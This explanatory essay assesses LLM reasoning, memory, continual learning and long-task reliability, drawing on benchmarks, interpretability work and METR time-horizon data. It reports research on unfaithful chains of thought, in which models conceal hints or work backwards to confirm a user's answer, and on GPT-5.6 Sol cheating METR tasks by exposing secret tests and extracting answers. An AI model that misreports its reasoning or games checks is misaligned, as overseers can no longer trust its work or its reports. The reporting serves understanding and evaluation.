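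Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures how noisy the model is, and the other counts roughly how many ways there are to go wrong. If there are two ways, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is about 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. That looks like a collapse, but the model is no worse at choosing a method for the long task than for the short one.

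Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one, which they attributed to an additional effect. Their account would also explain why the models did no better when Apple gave them the method, since they didn't lack it. Some of Apple's other results are harder to explain this way. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves in the ten-disk puzzle but after fewer than 50 in the twelve-disk puzzle, although the early moves are no harder.

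### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, three of them Apple's. The researchers report that the models do well on small puzzles but fail abruptly as the puzzles get larger, with accuracy often dropping by more than half. They take the abruptness as evidence against reasoning, because they think a model that truly reasoned would get worse gradually.

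That inference is weak, as their own arithmetic shows. They note that a model that gets each move right with probability p solves n disks with a probability of about p^(2ⁿ − 1). If p is 99.9%, the model solves eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. We should therefore expect accuracy to fall suddenly as disks are added, even if the model's error rate per move stays the same.

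The evidence from block-stacking is more favourable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at Blocks World, a block-stacking task, and that it did as well when the researchers disguised the problem so that it no longer looked like one about blocks. A model that relied on recalling Blocks World examples should have done worse on the disguised version. The number of tokens Gemini wrote also grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if the model were working through the stack block by block.

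Newer models still have trouble carrying out very long chains of steps in their own text. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, Sol and Opus, on unfamiliar problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, each model got 3 out of 100 right at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, one model got one right and the other got none. Both did far better when they could write and run code. In one case, accuracy rose from about 1% without tools to 44 out of 50 with them. Shojaee and colleagues had asked how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code, but at least on these problems, the models wrote code that followed the steps for them.

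### Which failures have lasted?

Models also make reasoning errors outside puzzles. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews several hundred studies of such errors. It distinguishes fundamental failures, which come from the way LLMs work and appear in many tasks, from limitations in particular fields. It also describes robustness failures, in which a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after a minor change. The review appeared in February 2026, but much of the work it covers tested models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may not have every failure it lists.

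Some failures have clearly become less common. In one family of tests, the model has to work out what a person in a story would believe, for example about the contents of a mislabelled box they haven't opened. GPT-3 mostly failed these tests and GPT-4 struggled with some that young children pass, while GPT-4o and o1-mini could solve many of the standard ones. The review also lists difficulty in working out a rule from a few examples. The models in the studies it cites did have this difficulty, but scores on the best-known test of this ability have since risen from almost nothing to over 90%.

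Models still cannot carry out long exact procedures without tools, as the results for Sol and Opus show. Developers can work around this failure more easily than the others.

Many other failures are hard to classify. Models have given different answers when the same facts came in a different order or wording, let an early number influence a later estimate, and contradicted their own moral judgements when somebody rephrased the question. Song and colleagues trace these failures partly to the human writing that models learn from, partly to the design of the networks, and partly to training on the preferences of human raters, who have their own biases. If that is right, better reasoning training may not remove them. They also warn that a bias that developers reduce in one setting often returns in another. Showing that these failures persist would require tests on models from 2026, however, and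 one of the newer models in the review's account of social reasoning, o1-mini, dates from 2024.

These failures matter for unattended work even if they are rare. An agent might approve a refund when the customer's complaint comes before the receipt but refuse it when the receipt comes first, and an average score would not show this inconsistency.

### Problems nobody wrote down the answer to

The best evidence for reasoning comes from problems whose answers a model couldn't have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, designs tests for this purpose. Each task in its ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need almost no knowledge, and each has its own rule. The foundation reports that leading models' scores rose from 3.0% in May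 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

A rise that fast might partly reflect practice, because the format was public and developers could train models on thousands of similar grids. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, changed the format. Each task is a small game without instructions, and the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

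The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its context. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and the 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference came from how the software handled information the model had already gathered. Practice on similar games could explain some of the six-month rise, but looking up old answers could not win a game whose rules the player has to discover.

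FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from the institute Epoch AI, with definite answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models.

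The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress exactly. OpenAI also helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so leakage into training is a reasonable worry. Even so, a rise from 5% to nearly 100% in about a year is hard to attribute to corrections and leaks alone.

Leaked answers are less of a worry with open problems. The FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 of them, all associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two, or about 3%, compared with almost 98% on Tier 4. A model's score on problems that mathematicians have solved is therefore still a poor guide to how it will do on open ones. But recall could explain the two successes only if somebody had already published solutions that specialists missed.

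In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says the model did it in one shot, and mentions this alongside the gold medals that reasoning models have won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

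The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Mitchell that the solution was very clever because it joined two parts of mathematics in a way that people hadn't really tried. He said mathematicians would consider that an aesthetic high point in a person's work. But he also wondered whether finding it might be fairly easy for a system that can draw on the entire literature and try a great many combinations, since one might occasionally work by luck.

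Mitchell agreed that combining two unexpected things and getting a result that works is creative. It reminded her of EURISKO, a decades-old program that, as she recalled, produced hundreds of mathematical ideas by combining concepts. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She pointed out that outsiders don't know how many wrong paths OpenAI's model tried, or how it recognised the right one.

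If the model recognised the right path itself, it did the part that EURISKO left to a person. Human mathematicians also do much of their work by trying many combinations and rejecting the bad ones. Strogatz's doubt is better understood as being about how far the ability extends. Broad knowledge and extensive search help a great deal in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, but much less in deciding whether a customer is telling the truth.

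### What happens inside a model

Behavioural tests can only suggest how a model gets its answers, so interpretability researchers try to look at the calculation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a more readable network to imitate its internal workings. Many parts of that network respond to one recognisable idea each, such as Texas.

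Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. Inside the model, the parts that represent Texas became active first and then contributed to the answer. To check that this step mattered, the researchers suppressed those parts and switched on the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had used one fact, that Dallas is in Texas, to find another, that the capital of Texas is Austin, rather than merely recalling that Dallas goes with Austin.

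The researchers also found a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin. A memorised association and a two-step inference both contributed to the answer, so a model can reason and recall at the same time.

This evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim for recall, in which a model never works out anything it hasn't stored. But the inference is very short, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

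### Does the chain of thought show how the model got its answer?

Reasoning models still need inspection even though they write their steps down, because those steps are also output. A model can produce a plausible explanation of a calculation that it did in some other way.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total while another computed that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. The model had learned to do sums and to explain them separately, and when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, as schools teach.

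They also gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, together with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model worked backwards from that answer and wrote an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader would have seen a normal calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models gave reasons for the answer as if they had seen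 no hint.

These results don't mean that every chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought is more likely to reflect the real calculation when the problem is too hard to solve without it. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything first, so the steps it writes may not be the ones it used, but it needs written steps to get through a long calculation. The Gemini model that wrote more tokens for each extra block was probably using them. Even then, a chain of thought may leave out why the model favoured one approach or what it noticed in the question.

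### Is simulated reasoning still reasoning?

Even if a model solved unfamiliar problems and every step it wrote was valid, some people would still say that it only simulates reasoning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who doesn't know Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also pointed out that simulating something on a computer doesn't produce the real thing, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Shojaee and colleagues use the room example to argue that a model could use tools well without comprehending the problem.

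The usual reply is that a simulated storm contains no water, but a simulated addition gives a real total, and a simulated proof proves the theorem if its steps are valid. By the practical definition in the first section, it doesn't matter what carries out the steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the steps to lead to a new goal. Solving an open problem would meet it, but repeating a memorised solution, such as a textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi, would not.

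Mitchell takes a position between these. She regards AI as an alien kind of intelligence that learns and works very differently from people, even though it learned from their writing. Her principles for studying it include varying the test questions and distinguishing a system's performance on a test from its ability. A person who passes an accountancy exam can nearly always read a receipt, because people learn the easier skill first. Nobody can assume the same of a model, as o1-preview's trouble with last year's prices shows.

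Her point matters a great deal for supervision, because a company needs to know whether a system that handles ordinary invoices well will also handle strange ones, and it can find out only by testing the system on strange ones. Searle's point hardly matters here, because if the system pays every invoice correctly, the company doesn't lose money when the system lacks understanding.

How far a supervisor can trust a model's explanations depends on the job. Somebody checking the tax calculation from the first section can compare each line with the tax rules. An agent's explanation of why it chose one supplier over another is harder to check. The reasons it gives may all be good, but it may still have chosen that supplier because of a sentence on the supplier's website that it never mentioned.

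## Have memory and recall improved, and are they the easier problem?

A model that reasons well still needs the right facts. It can get them from its weights, its context window, documents that software looks up for it, or notes it wrote earlier. Models have become much better at using long inputs but have made far less progress at learning from experience and keeping what they learn.

### Where a model can hold information

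The weights give a model quick access to a huge range of knowledge. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes that knowledge as lossy, fixed once training ends, and hard to inspect or update precisely. A developer can't look up a tax rate in the weights and change it, because the rate has no separate entry and the same weights contribute to a great many facts. If the model has learned a fact only weakly, its most likely answer may be made up, which researchers call hallucination.

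The context window holds the exact text, and the model uses it through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, then mixes the earlier tokens' values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. If the question is about a woman's expenses, the tokens that state her expenses should get a lot of weight.

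An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 of these comparisons, so an input ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) reports Dwarkesh Patel's view that, because of this, going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion is implausible without a new architecture. The input would be 500 times as long and need 250,000 times as many comparisons. The working data also grow, but only in proportion to the length. Patel gave a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3, at which a single conversation of a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes.

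Retrieval keeps most of the material outside the window. Typically, software splits documents into passages and gives each one a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the user's question into such a list, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the context. This is cheap to run, and a company can update a fact by replacing a document. The weak point is that the search can miss relevant passages. In the tax example from the first section, a search for "income tax owed" might find the woman's salary but miss an email in which she mentions buying a camera for her freelance work, so the total would be wrong.

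An agent can also write notes to a file, which the harness puts into the context of a later session. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that go further and give the agent a lasting workspace of files and logs, plus saved procedures it can reuse.

Notes also help with tasks that are too long for the window. When the window fills up, the harness can have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Cutting 100,000 tokens to 2,000 discards 98% of the text, and the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Suppose an agent reads an email with a supplier's new bank details, and notices that the email looks suspicious and that somebody should phone before paying. If the summary keeps only the bank details, the agent may later pay a fraudster. Managing the context well can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3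 suggest.

### Finding things in long inputs

GPT-3's context window held about 2,000 tokens in 2020, and leading models now accept a million or more. But accepting a long text is easier than using all of it. Researchers often test whether a model can use a long text by hiding a fact (the needle) in irrelevant text (the haystack) and asking the model to find it.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, ran such tests on several designs trained from scratch. A transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all LLMs, found a long random identifier 78% of the time in 4,000 tokens of text, but only 41% of the time in 16,000. RWKV-7, which compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size, fell from 64% to 6%. Compression avoids attention's rising computing demands on longer texts, but it has to discard detail, and a random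 identifier can't be reconstructed from the gist.

These models trained on about 50 billion tokens, compared with Llama 3's 15 trillion, so their scores are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how commercial models would do. On an easier test with a simple passkey, RWKV-7 found it almost every time at 16,000 tokens, while the transformer found it 80% of the time. Compression can therefore work very well for some kinds of information and very badly for others.

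Finding one fact is also easier than combining many. BABILong, another test, scatters the relevant facts through a long text and asks a question that depends on them. Behrouz and colleagues report that the large models in their comparison, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. A version of Llama with retrieval also got worse as the text grew, but it held up relatively well beyond 256,000. Those models are old, and the online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes newer ones as better at finding dense information in long inputs. But even a model with a million-token window may fail to use a relevant sentence in it.

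### Reasoning improved while long-term memory did not

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared memory directly with reasoning. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score models on ten abilities drawn from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points. These are the seven that matter most here:

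| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57 when vision, hearing and speed were included. Reasoning improved by 7 points while long-term memory storage didn't improve at all, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memory were the easier problem.

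The storage questions cover things an office worker does without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard colleagues discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds of storage: linking pieces of information, remembering the gist, and remembering exact wording.

Retrieval is the ability to recall knowledge already stored in a model's weights. GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly. Without search, neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, even though GPT-5 had almost full marks for general knowledge. One sample hallucination question was about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

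Some kinds of memory did improve. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ability to read long documents under reading and writing, where GPT-5 earned full marks for comprehension and GPT-4 did not. In reasoning, GPT-5 also lost half the points for finding general rules from examples and the single point for working out a sorting rule from feedback on its guesses.

The points are a rough measure. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so two graders could reach different totals, and a score of zero can hide small improvements. They also scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old. The later ARC-AGI results suggest that a current model would earn more of the reasoning points, but those results don't measure what it can retain from one week to the next.

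Despite GPT-5's zero for storage, a product built on it can still remember a customer's name, because its harness can save the name and supply it again. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", their term for using one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. They argue that long contexts are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. That matters if the goal is to measure human-like abilities, but a company that wants its invoices paid may not care whether the agent's memory relies on such workarounds, as long as it works.

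Adding up the points can make a missing ability look less serious than it is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports averages that fall sharply when any one score is very low. GPT-5's retrieval score is 33.5 out of 100 by an ordinary average but 0.1 by a geometric mean, because it scored zero for avoiding hallucinations.

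### Why not keep training the model?

Developers could try to fix the storage problem with continual learning, which updates the model's weights as it works. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at old ones.

A model with only two weights can show how this happens. It takes two numbers, x and y, and computes

output = a × x + b × y

Suppose the model has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using the weights a = 1 and b = 1. Now its developers train it to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Because y is 0, changing b has no effect on the error, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The model gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one is now 4. With a = 3 and b = −1, it would have answered both correctly, but training on the new example alone left b at 1.

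An LLM has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many abilities, so the same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, but that means repeating some of the original training. They can also penalise changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, as elastic weight consolidation does, but this leaves the model less free to learn. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a network of limited size also has to forget some things to make room for others.

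A day at work also supplies very little training data. A clerk who hears once that a supplier has moved to monthly invoices will usually remember it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that developers who try to update a model's weights from its daily experience usually cause catastrophic forgetting or have enough useful data for only a very small update.

### Google's Nested Learning

*Introducing Nested Learning*, by Google researchers Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), compares today's LLMs to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

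Behrouz and colleagues describe this in terms of how often each part of a model changes. Attention takes account of every new token, while the blocks of weights that store most of the model's knowledge don't change at all after training. The researchers propose filling the gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block has its own interval, C, and after every C tokens it changes as follows:

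new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (step size × gradient)

The gradient measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A block's weights stay the same between updates. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every several thousand. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while the slow ones retain what they learn for longer. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it, and the design gives the fast block a way to recover it.

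The researchers built a model called Hope that combines this chain with a version of Titans, an earlier Google design. Titans has a separate memory module, which it updates when new information is very different from what the module already holds (Kahn, 2025, *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*). Hope's version also learns how to change its own update process.

They tested the idea in two ways. First, they took Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, made some of the blocks updatable and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories of text, including 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The modified models were more accurate than three alternatives: elastic weight consolidation, a method with an external learner, and the same Llama models relying on their context windows alone.

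In a harder test, a model learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. The ordinary version did reasonably well when it learned only one language, but it lost most of its gains when it learned them one after the other. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well after learning both as the ordinary version did on each language separately.

The researchers also trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. At that size, it averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard transformer. Removing the chain of blocks lowered the score by less than a percentage point, so the chain accounts for only part of that lead. After extra training on BABILong, Hope still did well on texts of up to 10 million tokens, far beyond the length at which GPT-4 failed. But GPT-4 had no such extra training, and the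 researchers say that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without it.

Transformers were still better at looking up exact details. On one test, they found 67% of the requested information, while Hope found 42%. When searching 16,000 tokens for a random identifier, the transformer succeeded 41% of the time and Hope 25%. Another version of Hope, which keeps ordinary attention and adds the updatable blocks, roughly matched the transformer on that test. A practical system might therefore need attention for exact details and changing weights for lasting knowledge.

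This is promising evidence that models can forget less, but the largest Hope model trained from scratch has about one five-hundredth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3, and learning 77 categories is much simpler than learning a job over several months. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. If their method or another one eventually does what more data and computing power could not, it would be a breakthrough under the strict definition, but in learning and memory rather than reasoning.

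### Is learning on the job the main obstacle?

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. He disagrees with people who think that today's models could transform the economy even if AI progress stopped, and that large companies are just slow to adopt them. He says he has probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build LLM tools for the podcast's post-production work, and that it is hard to get ordinary, humanlike labour out of them. A new employee may be bad at this work in the first week and good at it after six months of feedback, but an LLM doesn't improve with practice in this way.

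Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel. By December 2025 AI companies were paying for practice environments to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People, by contrast, don't need to rehearse every program they might use. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

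Patel's argument is stronger as a claim about AGI than about unattended work. A bookkeeping agent only has to work with one company's software and rules, and its developers can train it on the software in advance. That training serves its purpose if the agent then does the job, even if it could never learn a different one, such as editing podcasts.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks continual learning may be unnecessary. *In-context learning presupposes context engineering* summarises his argument that existing training methods may be enough if the context window can hold what the model needs to know about a particular job. It objects that a person or some software still has to find that information, organise it and keep it up to date. If a person does that work, the company still has a human in the loop, who prepares the agent's input instead of checking its output.

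*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that the models can do much of this themselves, and that context and written notes can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. It predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using their notes. Not all models are good at this yet. In one of the essay's examples, Claude ignored an irrelevant note, but Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always found a way to bring it up. The essay is one person's assessment and says that its plan for training models to use memory is untested.

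Notes also have an advantage over human learning because a company can copy them. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that once he works out how to make AI do something, the work is done. A company has to train each new clerk, but it can give the same instructions to a thousand agents. Patel sees even more potential in models that really learn on the job. According to TBPN Digest, he thinks a model that pooled what it learned as an accountant, a coder and a researcher would in effect be superintelligent.

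Some companies are betting that notes won't be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of a start-up called Engram say they aim to build new knowledge deeply into a model's weights. They have a commercial interest in the idea, but one of them, Jessy Lin, expects the different approaches to be combined. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through the weights may be closer than most people think, and warns that much safety research assumes a model's weights stay fixed. A company that tested an agent in January would have less reason to trust the results in June if the agent had been changing its own weights since.

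Whether notes are enough depends largely on how much of a job people can write down. An agent that reads "Pay this supplier on the fifth and phone before changing any bank details" every morning doesn't need to have learned it. A podcast editor's sense of which moments will interest listeners is closer to the tacit skill that Peter Denning describes. An editor could write pages about it and still leave out most of what makes the choices good.

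## Why do long tasks fail when each step is within reach?

An agent that pays a company's invoices has to open each email, find the amount, match it to an order, check the bank details, enter the payment and file a record. A current model can do any one of these steps correctly almost every time, but it will still make many mistakes over a month's invoices.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the job. The chance of getting through n steps is then

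P(success) = pⁿ

With a 99% chance of success at each step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it completes them about 90% of the time. The second agent may be no better at working out what to do and only make fewer mistakes, so an unreliable agent can fail at long tasks even when its reasoning is good enough.

One way to raise p is to use a better model. Another is to add a checker, such as a program or a second model that inspects each step before the agent continues. If the checker catches and repairs 90% of errors, it cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A second checker that caught 90% of the remaining errors would raise it to 99%.

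Real checkers do worse than this. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it will probably miss many of the same errors. Checkers also spoil some correct work, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's model did when it revised its answers. Suppose the first checker repairs 90% of errors but also ruins one correct step in 200. Accuracy per step rises only to about 99.4%, and the agent finishes 100 steps 55% of the time.

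The steps also may not be independent, which can help or hurt the agent. An agent that notices at step 60 that it misread an amount at step 12 can go back and fix it, so pⁿ underestimates its chance of success. But if it has already complained to the supplier about the wrong amount, the first mistake has caused a second.

### Carrying out a plan

An agent might fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by giving models the method and all the information they needed. The prompt included a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the researchers named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

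Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This can happen because, by the formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a test of single steps but increases the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693. Models can therefore keep getting much better at long tasks even when their progress on short tests seems to be levelling off.

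Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. This makes some sense because the models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a page full of bad sums is likely to continue with another.

Larger models had this problem too. Models that wrote a chain of thought before answering were much less affected, so developers already use at least a partial fix. A harness can also help by correcting the record or by starting a new session with only the verified results. The problem is another possible explanation for why models in Apple's puzzle study failed even when the researchers gave them the solution method.

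### Measuring how long a task an agent can do

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses more realistic tasks than adding numbers, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It ranks them by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

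METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task and scores the results automatically.
3. It fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

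   P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

4. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes a person, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, so a company's own staff would often need less time for the same work.

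METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026, METR reported that only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer had measured human times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way.

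Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

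Sol's behaviour matters more than its exact horizon to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The 90% checker in the calculation above only works if the agent's mistakes are unintentional. An agent that looks for ways around the checker can pass every check without doing the work.

### One failure rate for every minute?

Half the time is far too seldom for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter ones. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

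horizon at success rate q = 50% horizon × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability.

The formula fitted well at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the formula predicts 19 minutes. The formula has been less accurate since, as these figures show. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the figures for the middle three models from METR's data file in October 2026.

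| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 232 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 186 min | at least 309 min |

The confidence intervals are wide (5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon), but all five models fall short of the prediction. They fail more often on fairly short tasks than they would if their failure rate were constant.

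Human success rates also depart from the constant-failure-rate model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that the data mix people of different ability.

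Ord has since changed his mind about AI agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts a new analysis in which every model's failure rate falls as a task proceeds, so an agent that gets through the beginning is less likely to fail later. The 99% horizon would then be even shorter than he first thought. How much shorter depends on the curve used, and two curves fit the data about equally well even though one gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the other. Ord calls the true values "deeply uncertain".

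Estimates at this end of the curve are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, Ord's original formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve, extended from the 50% and 80% values in the table, gives 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to the choice of method and to faulty tasks.

### Bad luck or a task that is too hard?

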